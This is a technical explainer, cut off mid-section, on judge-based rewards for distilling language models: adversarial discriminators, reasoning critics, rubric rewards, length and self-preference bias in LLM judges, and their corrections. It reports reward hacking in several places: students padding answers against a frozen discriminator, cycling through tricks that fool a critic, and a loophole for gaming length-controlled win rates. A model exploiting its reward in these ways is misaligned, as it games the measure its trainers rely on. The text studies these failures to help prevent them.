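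The largest student scored slightly higher than its teacher on all four sets of questions, which is odd for a method that aims at imitation. Its answers on the main test were also a third longer than the teacher's (439 tokens against 329), whereas a perfect imitator would have matched the teacher's length. For each student, Ye and colleagues reported the best-scoring checkpoint whose answers were of acceptable length, an advantage the teacher didn't have.

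### Where the reward leads

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what an ideal discriminator would reward. If it could give every answer any score, the scores that minimise the loss would be

$$D^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term *c(x)* is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the reward of on-policy distillation, summed over the whole answer. An ideal discriminator would therefore recover from text alone the reward that on-policy distillation computes from the teacher's probabilities.

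Suppose the teacher mentions the legal deadline in 60% of its letters, the student mentions it in 30%, and the letters don't otherwise differ. Mentioning the deadline then earns log(0.6/0.3), or about +0.69, and omitting it earns −0.56. Once the student reaches 60%, both earn 0 and training stops changing how often it mentions the deadline. If the student reached 90%, mentioning the deadline would earn −0.41 and omitting it +1.39, so training would push the student back towards omitting it, even though that makes the letter worse. A reward for winning would keep pushing the student to mention the deadline more often, as long as the judge prefers letters that include it.

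Real students stay well short of this end point. When Ma and colleagues repeated GAD with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen student, the discriminator picked out the teacher's answer an average of 89% of the time during training.

### Why the discriminator has to keep learning

Suppose a discriminator has learned that the teacher's letters cite the law more often than the student's. If the discriminator's training then stops, the student can raise its score by citing ten statutes in every letter, because the discriminator was never trained on such letters and hasn't learned to score them low. If the training continues, these letters soon appear among the losing answers and their scores fall.

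Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a student's answers, then froze it. Within about 300 steps of training against it, the student was hacking the reward by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such reward hacking over the full run.

Updating the discriminator only on the student's latest answers creates another problem. If the student stops inventing statutes for a while, examples of that mistake disappear from the discriminator's training data. The discriminator may then stop penalising invented statutes, and the student can start producing them again.

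Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent pairs, enough for about 16 steps, and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on fresh rollouts, and the discriminator processes no more pairs than before. Old pairs add bias because they describe earlier versions of the student. Ma and colleagues show that the pool makes the reward more accurate only if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds.

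They trained two students on GPT-5 Chat's answers and had three models judge the results, using the same kind of score as Ye and colleagues. The table gives averages over four sets of questions:

| Student | Judge | Before | Copying | GAD | GAD with old pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
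| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Old pairs helped in every row, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. The table is also an independent check on GAD, whose lead over copying ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points. For the Qwen student, two of the three judges gave GAD and copying almost the same score.

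It's less clear that the pool helped by reducing forgetting. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it. Six lapses seem too few to explain the whole gain, though the discriminator may also have forgotten things without its accuracy falling that far.

### When the discriminator has too easy a job

A discriminator can also be too good at telling the models apart. If every rollout lacks something that the teacher's answer always has, that one feature is enough to identify the teacher, and the loss falls almost to zero. The discriminator then gets little training signal for ranking the student's rollouts against one another, but GRPO uses only the differences between their rewards. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so it turns tiny, meaningless differences into full-sized advantages.

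The warm-up is meant to prevent this by bringing the student closer to the teacher first. When Ye and colleagues skipped the student's part of the warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8, which was only slightly above the 49.2 it reached by copying alone. Giving the 3B student a larger, 7B discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GAD on competition mathematics in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. The teacher was GPT-5.2, and the student was Qwen3-4B, a much weaker model, answering without long reasoning. The student's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose only from 24.2% to 27.5%. They suggest that the discriminator saturated early because the student started so far from the teacher.

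### Style instead of quality

A discriminator that ranks the rollouts well may still be ranking them by style rather than quality. Its training labels show which model wrote each answer, and style is often the easiest way to tell.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels to deal with this. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from examples of good behaviour.) They counted a student's solution as a good example if its final answer agreed with the expert's. They also made bad examples by changing a number or an arithmetic sign in the expert's solutions. Both the good and the bad examples then included student and expert text, so style no longer revealed the label.

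A 3B Qwen student reached 31% accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) when the labels depended only on who wrote the solution. When the labels also took into account whether the solution agreed with the expert's answer, accuracy rose to 56%. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 when the corrupted solutions were added. Adding them hardly changed the student's accuracy, but it made the reward better at choosing among finished solutions.

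With one reward per solution, this method beat copying the expert in seven of nine combinations of student and benchmark. Training with a separate reward for every token was much less stable. A 7B Qwen student trained that way scored 38.4% on GSM8K, compared with 85.8% with the single reward and 70.1% with copying. The same kind of per-token reward was good at locating errors in a solution, so a reward can be informative and still work poorly for training.

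The change in labels only works when there is a short final answer to compare, which a letter to a landlord doesn't have. It also treats the expert's answer as correct every time, so when the expert gets a problem wrong, a student's correct solution is labelled a bad example.

Resemblance to the teacher can be a poor guide to quality even when the teacher's exact probabilities are available. Hong and colleagues collected 3,120 solutions to 30 AIME problems and checked whether the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave correct solutions a higher average probability per token than incorrect ones. A random correct solution had a higher average than a random incorrect one only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The pairs mixed solutions to different problems, so differences between the problems may explain part of this result.

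### A critic that reasons about both answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) replaced the scoring layer with a critic that reads the question and both answers, writes out its reasoning, and then picks one answer or declares a tie. The same language model is both student and critic. As critic, it gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and, in the mathematics runs, 0.55 for a tie. As student, it gets 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

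The tie option matters most when the answers are equally good. Without it, the critic would have to guess, so the student's reward would be random. With these rewards, a critic whose confidence is below 55% gets a higher average reward by declaring a tie, which gives the student a steady 0.6.

Cai and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24; on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems; and on poetry. GPT-5 compared the students' poems with published poems held back from training. In the DPO runs, the expert's answer was always the preferred one.

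| Training | Countdown accuracy (1.5B) | DeepMath accuracy (7B) | Poetry win rate (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Copying the expert | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reasoning critic | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Automatic checking | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Training against the critic beats copying by a far larger margin than GAD does, probably in part because the expert data contained final answers without the reasoning behind them. Copying those answers could not teach the student how to reach them. A student trained against the critic could find its own reasoning, and on Countdown it learned to try combinations, check them and start again.

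The mathematics results also suggest that a reasoning critic can take correctness into account. Working out which of two answers is right helps it tell which came from the expert. On DeepMath, the 1.5B student scored 41.3% with the full method and 35.9% without the critic's reasoning, because the critic then rated every pair a tie.

Forgetting was a problem here too, so half of the critic's training pairs came from a store of all the student's past answers. Without that store, the student cycled through tricks that worked on the current critic until training broke down, and accuracy fell to 35.4%. On poetry, the rewards swung up and down even with the store.

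This critic can reward a student for surpassing the expert, but probably not for long. The critic is prompted to pick the better answer, so an unusually good poem may well beat the expert's and earn the full reward. But the critic is itself rewarded for finding the expert's answer, so if the student's poems were regularly better, the critic would get the most reward by picking the worse poem in each pair. None of the students came near that point. The best one still lost three-quarters of its comparisons on poetry.

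### Turning the differences into criteria

Hong and colleagues' own method uses the contrast between teacher and student only to choose the grading criteria. GPT-5.2 reads four teacher answers and eight student rollouts, and writes 4 to 12 criteria with weights from 1 to 5. It then checks each rollout separately, without access to the teacher's answers. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the rollout meets. In one example, a partly correct solution earned 17 of 22 points and an invented one earned 5, while a judge that gave each solution a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55.

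The instructions for writing criteria favour strengths that most of the teacher's answers have and most of the student's lack. They forbid criteria that reward an answer for matching the teacher's wording, method or final answer.

Hong and colleagues compared this method with GAD using the same student, teacher and training data. They also included a version in which GPT-5.2 gave each rollout only an overall score. HealthBench tests answers to medical questions.

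| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HealthBench | AIME 2025, with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 20.8 | 83.3 | 59.6 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 83.6 | 61.3 |
| Overall score from the teacher | 62.5 | 56.6 | 84.5 | 65.5 |
| Criteria | 65.0 | 58.8 | 84.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (teacher) | 80.8 | 67.1 | 92.8 | 67.1 |

The overall score did nearly as well as the criteria, so most of the gain came from having GPT-5.2 assess the student's work. GPT-5.2 can solve many of these problems itself, whereas GAD's discriminator learned only from the labels. GAD also gained little when the student reasoned at length and started close to the teacher, so the gap between student and teacher can't fully explain its weak results. On HealthBench, the most open-ended of these tests, no method made much difference.

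The teacher's answers helped only when there were several of them. The student scored 65.0% on AIME 2024 with four teacher answers, 47.1% with one, and 62.3% with none, when the criteria came from the problem and the student's rollouts. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop with one answer to criteria that include that solution's incidental choices and penalise other valid approaches. Judges that compare every rollout with one stored answer could make the same mistake.

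A reward based on criteria can, in principle, train a student to outperform its teacher. No single teacher answer has to meet every criterion, so a student that meets them all may write something better than any of the four teacher answers. But the student gets no reward for a merit that no criterion mentions.

The student narrowly passed its teacher in the last column of the table. The percentages correspond to 330 correct attempts out of 480 for the student and 322 for GPT-5.2. With long reasoning, the student remained behind on all six other benchmarks, including AIME 2024, where it scored 75.4% to the teacher's 80.8%.

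## How does a preference for long answers distort the reward?

A judge that prefers longer answers rewards the student for extra words as well as for quality. To see the effect, suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing a rollout over the teacher's answer are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (q_{\text{rollout}} - q_{\text{teacher}}) + c\,(L_{\text{rollout}} - L_{\text{teacher}})$$

Here *q* is an answer's quality, *L* is its length in hundreds of words, and *c* is the amount of quality that the judge treats as equal to 100 extra words. If *c* is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and the teacher's letter to the landlord has 300 words. A student's letter of the same quality wins 50% of the time if it also has 300 words, 57% if it has 400, and 71% if it has 600.

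The teacher's length affects all rollouts alike. If the teacher's letter had 500 words, the same three letters would win 35%, 43% and 57% of the time, in the same order as before. A longer teacher answer therefore has the same effect as a better one. The student's answers grow because of *c*, the slope in the rollout's own length, and a teacher that writes briefly doesn't prevent this. In the offline route, however, the student also trains on the teacher's text and can pick up its length directly.

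Even a small slope matters, because its effect accumulates over rounds of training. Suppose the student's letters are equally good and average 300 words, with a standard deviation of 80. A letter 80 words longer than average wins 56% of the time, an edge nobody would notice in a handful of comparisons. The winning letters average about 10 words more than the whole group. If each round of training moves the student's average to that of its winners, and the spread stays the same, the average reaches 600 words after about 40 rounds. Growth slows as the student wins more often. If the rollouts compete with one another instead, their opponents get longer too, so growth doesn't slow and the average doubles in just over 30 rounds.

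Answers stop getting longer when more words would lower quality by more than the judge's preference for length adds to the reward. Suppose a letter is best at 300 words and loses 0.1 points of quality when it is 100 words too long and 0.4 when it is 200 words too long, with the loss growing as the square of the excess. If the biased judge adds 0.3 points for every 100 extra words, its reward is highest at 450 words. It chooses the 450-word letter over the 300-word one 56% of the time, compared with 44% for an unbiased judge.

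### How strongly do judges prefer length?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question, averaging about 64 words, then expanded it to about 178 words without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

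A score near zero could also mean that the judge doesn't notice when an answer is incomplete. To test this, Soumik paired 25 thorough answers of about 485 words each with copies cut to about 40% of their length, so the longer answer in each pair is better. A third test compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type.

| Judge | Preference for longer answer | Chose the complete answer | Preference for markdown |
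|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Claude and GPT-4o didn't favour padding but did recognise complete answers, which suggests that they judged content rather than length. We can learn less about the other three judges from the second test, because a judge that only counted words would also pass it.

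With only 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the original rather than the padded one. The experiments are also from spring 2025, and newer judges may behave differently. Still, if we split ties evenly, the three positive scores mean that the longer answer won 62% to 72% of the time. For answers this short, that is very roughly a *c* of 0.4 to 0.8, so the 0.3 in the example isn't an exaggeration.

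Asking the judges to reason step by step raised GPT-4o's score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. When they also filled in a scoring rubric and judged each pair in both orders, GPT-4o scored +0.28 and Claude +0.14. This last procedure also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on another benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a judge can become more accurate overall and still reward the student more for long answers.

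For every judge except Llama, the preference for markdown was stronger than any preference about length. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts on 30 of these pairs, while four of the judges chose it in 73% to 97%. In the model above, using markdown sways Claude as much as adding about 550 words. However, a student can switch to markdown only once but can keep adding words. The preference also depends on the task, since for creative writing Claude had none and GPT-4o preferred prose.

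Student models learn the judge's preference for long answers. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than those from models trained partly on rule-based rewards. Answers also grew sharply under Direct Nash Optimization.

Some learned reward models are biased towards short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models preferred a correct solution of a school mathematics problem to an incorrect one. A Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI did so 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was verbose. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 84% when it was verbose. A correction that assumes every judge prefers long answers would make the Llama-based model worse.

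### Longer answers can be better

A letter that states the deposit, the date the tenant moved out and the legal deadline is longer and better than one that leaves them out. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured the information in answers and found that longer ones contained more. It concludes that length raises the win rate mainly by adding information.

So if long letters win more often, that doesn't necessarily mean that *c* is above zero. Some of the difference belongs in *q*, and a correction that removed the whole correlation between length and reward would also penalize the student for including the deadline, or for giving a detailed answer when someone asked for one. A good correction removes only the preference for length that remains between answers of equal quality. That preference is hard to measure because nobody observes quality directly.

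### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction applies to the final test. Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts on AlpacaEval:

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{opponent}}}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. The first term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent. The middle term is the effect of length, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is a weight fitted separately for each model. Dubois and colleagues used tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1, because they expected each further increase in length to matter less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction *x*.

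The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability of winning over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.8, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted chance of winning is 60% with the length term and 45% without it.

Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its plain win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

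The adjustment doesn't completely remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a single Llama model varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

The length correction can be badly wrong for a model whose answers are nearly all much longer than the opponent's. Between two and four standard deviations, tanh rises only from 0.96 to almost 1, so the length term is nearly the same for every answer and the regression can't separate it from θ, the model's general advantage. To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs some long and some short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a student's answers have grown fivefold, its corrected result is therefore partly a guess about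 how its shorter answers would have done.

A model's owner can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left unchanged only the strongest answers that were about as long as the opponent's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%. Such a loophole would be more serious in a training reward, because the student could find it by trial and error.

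### Why checking the judge beforehand isn't enough

The AI company MiniMax (2025) ran into length bias while training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, it collected answers from several models and used a tournament to choose a reference for each prompt. A reward model then compared each answer M1 produced in training with the reference and scored it −1 if it was worse, 0 if it was similar and 1 if it was better.

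The reward model scored longer answers higher even when a concise one might have been better. MiniMax tried to fix this before reinforcement learning by training the reward model on answers of more varied length and quality, adding examples designed to expose its weaknesses, and changing its architecture. These measures "frequently failed" to prevent length bias during the student's training.

MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout the run. If answers grew longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, it immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also clipped and normalised the rewards to limit the effect of extreme values. MiniMax gives no thresholds and no comparison with an unmonitored run, so it is unclear how much this helped.

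*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for such failures. Researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training moves the student towards answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward, correction and test answers, and change only the starting model. Every possible test on the fixed answers gives the same result in all four cases, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case. In the other three, it shifts the bias to another feature, lowers quality or does both.

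### Correcting the reward during training

A simple remedy is to count only comparisons between answers of similar length. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen3-8B as both student and judge, comparing the student's rollouts with one another. A win counted only if the two lengths differed by less than 20%, and the reward was the loser's length divided by the winner's. If the losing letter has 300 words, a 270-word winner earns 1.11, a 330-word winner earns 0.91 and a 400-word winner earns nothing.

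During training on summaries, the model's average output stayed near 600 tokens with these rules but passed 1,000 within a few iterations without them. In the final tests, the trained model's summaries were still 12% longer than the original model's and its stories 21% longer, so the rules slowed growth but didn't stop it. On AlpacaEval, its answers became slightly shorter, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Ou and colleagues removed both rules at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered more.

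The 20% rule would work differently with a stored teacher answer. If the teacher's letter has 300 words, only letters of about 240 to 360 words can win. If letters outside that range count as losses, the student learns to write at the teacher's length, which is a problem when the teacher is wordy. If the update ignores them, a student that writes much longer or shorter letters learns nothing.

Cao and colleagues allow comparisons at any length but give the shortest winner the largest reward. They multiply each winner's reward by the shortest winner's length divided by its own, so winners of 200, 300 and 400 words get 1, 0.67 and 0.5. Every loser gets −1 whatever its length, so even a long winner scores higher than a short loser. Cao and colleagues did not test this rule separately from the rest of their method. It would also do little against a strong teacher, because few answers would win,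 and an answer that is the only winner in its group gets the full reward however long it is.

Researchers who train their own reward model can try to remove its length preference. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicted its scores from length alone. They then trained the reward model further so that its scores still matched human preferences but no longer correlated with the network's predictions. The predicted scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. A fixed penalty per word can't match that curve, because a penalty that is right for short answers is too harsh for long ones.

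Each corrected reward model labeled pairs of answers, and a Qwen student was trained on the labels with DPO. The table compares the results with those from a fixed penalty and from ODIN, an earlier method that scores length and quality separately. The win rates are against the student's starting model.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
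| Uncorrected | 58.6% | 61.7% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 57.7% | 62.9% | 227 |
| ODIN | 58.9% | 63.2% | 244 |
| Fitted length effect removed | 62.2% | 67.3% | 174 |

The student trained with the new method won more often even without length control, although its answers were the shortest. The reward model's accuracy on human preferences hardly changed overall, but it fell from 81% to 74% when people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 57% to 66% when they had preferred the shorter one.

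Removing the length signal helps a reward model only if the model has other grounds for judging answers. In *One Bias After Another*, removing it improved the Allen Institute's model from 56% to 76% on verbose correct solutions, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa fell from 84% to 47%, about chance, so its earlier success on these pairs had come from length.

### When answers become too short

A correction that is too strong reverses the bias. In the example where a letter is best at 300 words, a penalty of 0.3 per 100 words would exactly cancel the judge's preference. A penalty of 0.5 would give 200-word letters the highest reward.

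Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from a reward model's score. Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions answered in the model's own words, from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from an average of 80% to 84% and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes. Penalising length discourages a model from expressing doubt, because caveats take up words. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed the problem.

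Some corrections look successful only because researchers average over many prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it from the reward. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models now gave shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the student would have learned from this new bias. They recommend testing corrections on the trained student's answers, and tracking how confident and flattering those answers are as well as their length and accuracy.

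## Do judges favour answers that resemble their own?

The strongest available model often serves as both teacher and judge, so it compares each rollout with its own answer. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Family preference* is a tendency to favour answers from related models, such as other versions from the same company. *Preference leakage* is a tendency to favour students trained on data from the judge or a related model.

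All three are hard to measure, because a judge that picks its own answer may be right. Researchers therefore need to estimate how often an unbiased judge would have picked it.

Tsai and colleagues credit early evidence of self-preference to Zheng and colleagues, who introduced MT-Bench in 2023. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a model favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. In experiments with news summaries, a model's self-preference rose linearly with its ability to recognise its own writing.

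A judge may favour answers like its own for reasons other than recognising them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that two copies of one model tend to reach the same opinion, so one will often agree with the other's answer without knowing who wrote it. A model also assigns a high probability to text like its own and may score it higher for that reason, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). In training, a judge that favours only text it recognises as its own would favour the teacher's answer, while one that favours familiar text would also favour any rollout that resembles that answer.

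### Is the judge's own answer simply better?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges' preference for their own answers on mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions, whose answers can be checked automatically. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one answer was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own, they were right 95% to 97% of the time in mathematics and 81% to 89% of the time on the other two tasks. Most of the strong judges' self-preference was therefore justified.

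That figure can make a biased judge look accurate, however. If a judge's own answer is correct in 95% of these cases, it can choose itself every time and still be right 95% of the time. Bias shows more clearly when the judge's answer is wrong and the other is right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Weaker judges generally did so less often.

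When a judge prefers its own wrong answer, the reason may have little to do with who wrote it. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time, only the difference of four points counts as self-preference. The paper repeated four earlier studies with this control, which explained on average 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

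Some self-preference remained on open-ended tasks. For AlpacaEval's instructions, a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse. Qwen2.5 judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters favoured their own worse answers over other models' worse answers by 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points, respectively. The three smaller Qwen judges showed no such preference. So the reply that strong models prefer their own answers for good reason is mostly right about checkable tasks, but it doesn't fully explain larger judges' preferences on open-ended ones.

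### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones and saw every pair in both orders.

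The measure of bias starts with how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline from pairs written by two other models, which is how often the judge chose one designated answer in both orders. They also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. The table shows six of the 20 judges:

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference | Accuracy on clear pairs |
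|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Accuracy on clear pairs didn't predict fairness. Of the 13 judges with at least 80% accuracy, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

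These differences may not be pure self-preference. The baseline can't remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. It counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A judge that likes long answers will therefore seem to favour itself if it writes the longest ones, and to favour others if it writes the shortest.

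The classification of answers as equal is also uncertain. The two scoring models' ratings correlated at 0.66, and human experts agreed with the classification for 79.8% of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample.

### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one student model to copy GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 prompts and another to copy Gemini 1.5 Flash's. They then compared the two students' answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, once with GPT-4o as judge and once with Gemini.

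The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its relative advantage is 20%. The score is the average of the two students' relative advantages, so it can't be read as percentage points.

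| Relation between the judge and the source of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

Tsai and colleagues cite average leakage of about 24% for the same model and 3–9% within a family. The family range matches the original results from Li and colleagues, but the 24% is the average over the two benchmarks for only one student model, Mistral 7B, and one pair of judges. Li and colleagues tested two student models with three pairs of judges, and the six scores range from −0.1% to 27.9% and average 15.2%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other, so all the large scores come from pairs that include Gemini.

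If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 62% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about half a point.

The judges were no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. But a small classifier trained on the students' answers identified which of three students had written an answer with 82% accuracy, so the students had picked up detectable habits from their teachers. This suggests that familiarity explains leakage better than recognition does.

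Training on a model's verdicts instead of its text leaked much less, with a leakage score of 5.2% when the students learned from GPT-4o's and Gemini's preferences through DPO. A reward for winning also passes on verdicts, so it may leak less than training on the model's text. But Li and colleagues used a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning gives the student many chances to find out what its judge scores highly.

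### How the bias affects the reward

A judge can give a constant bonus to the teacher's answer alone or to any answer that resembles it. Suppose the teacher's letter to the landlord has a quality score of 1.0. The student writes one plain letter that also scores 1.0 and another, in the teacher's formal style, that scores 0.7. The table shows each letter's chance of beating the teacher's when the bonus is half a point, about the size of the lead in the leakage example.

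| Student's letter | Quality | Unbiased judge | Bonus for the teacher's answer only | Bonus for the teacher's manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 50% | 38% | 38% |
| In the teacher's manner | 0.7 | 43% | 31% | 43% |

A constant bonus lowers both letters' chances of winning but leaves the plain one ahead, as a slightly stronger reference answer would. If the letters start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the best policy writes the plain letter about twice as often as the formal one, with or without this bonus.

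The bonus for manner reverses the order. The teacher's letter and the formal letter both receive it, so it cancels out when they are compared, but the plain letter does not. The best policy now writes the formal letter 1.6 times as often as the plain one, even though the formal letter is worse. The student drifts towards the teacher's manner, much as it would with a discriminator, and loses some quality as it does so. Once every rollout is formal, all of them get the bonus and the pull towards formality stops, unlike the pull towards longer answers.

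A constant bonus for the teacher still makes the student look weaker than it is, and it wastes more training when wins are already rare. If each rollout has a 5% chance of winning, a bonus of half a point raises the share of silent groups from 66% to 78%. In the offline route, the same bonus would make the judge prefer the teacher's answer over an equally good student answer 62% of the time instead of 50%, so the student would train on more of the teacher's text.

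When a judge compares rollouts only with one another, it can still prefer the one whose style is most like its own, even though there is no longer a teacher's answer for it to favour.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (November 2026), Garg had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, with signs of a general shift across stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Under GRPO, only this slight favouritism would steer the student, because a shift shared by all rollouts cancels out. This is some reassurance about judges that share the student's or teacher's character, though models can also resemble each other in other ways.

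### Judges trained on a teacher's verdicts

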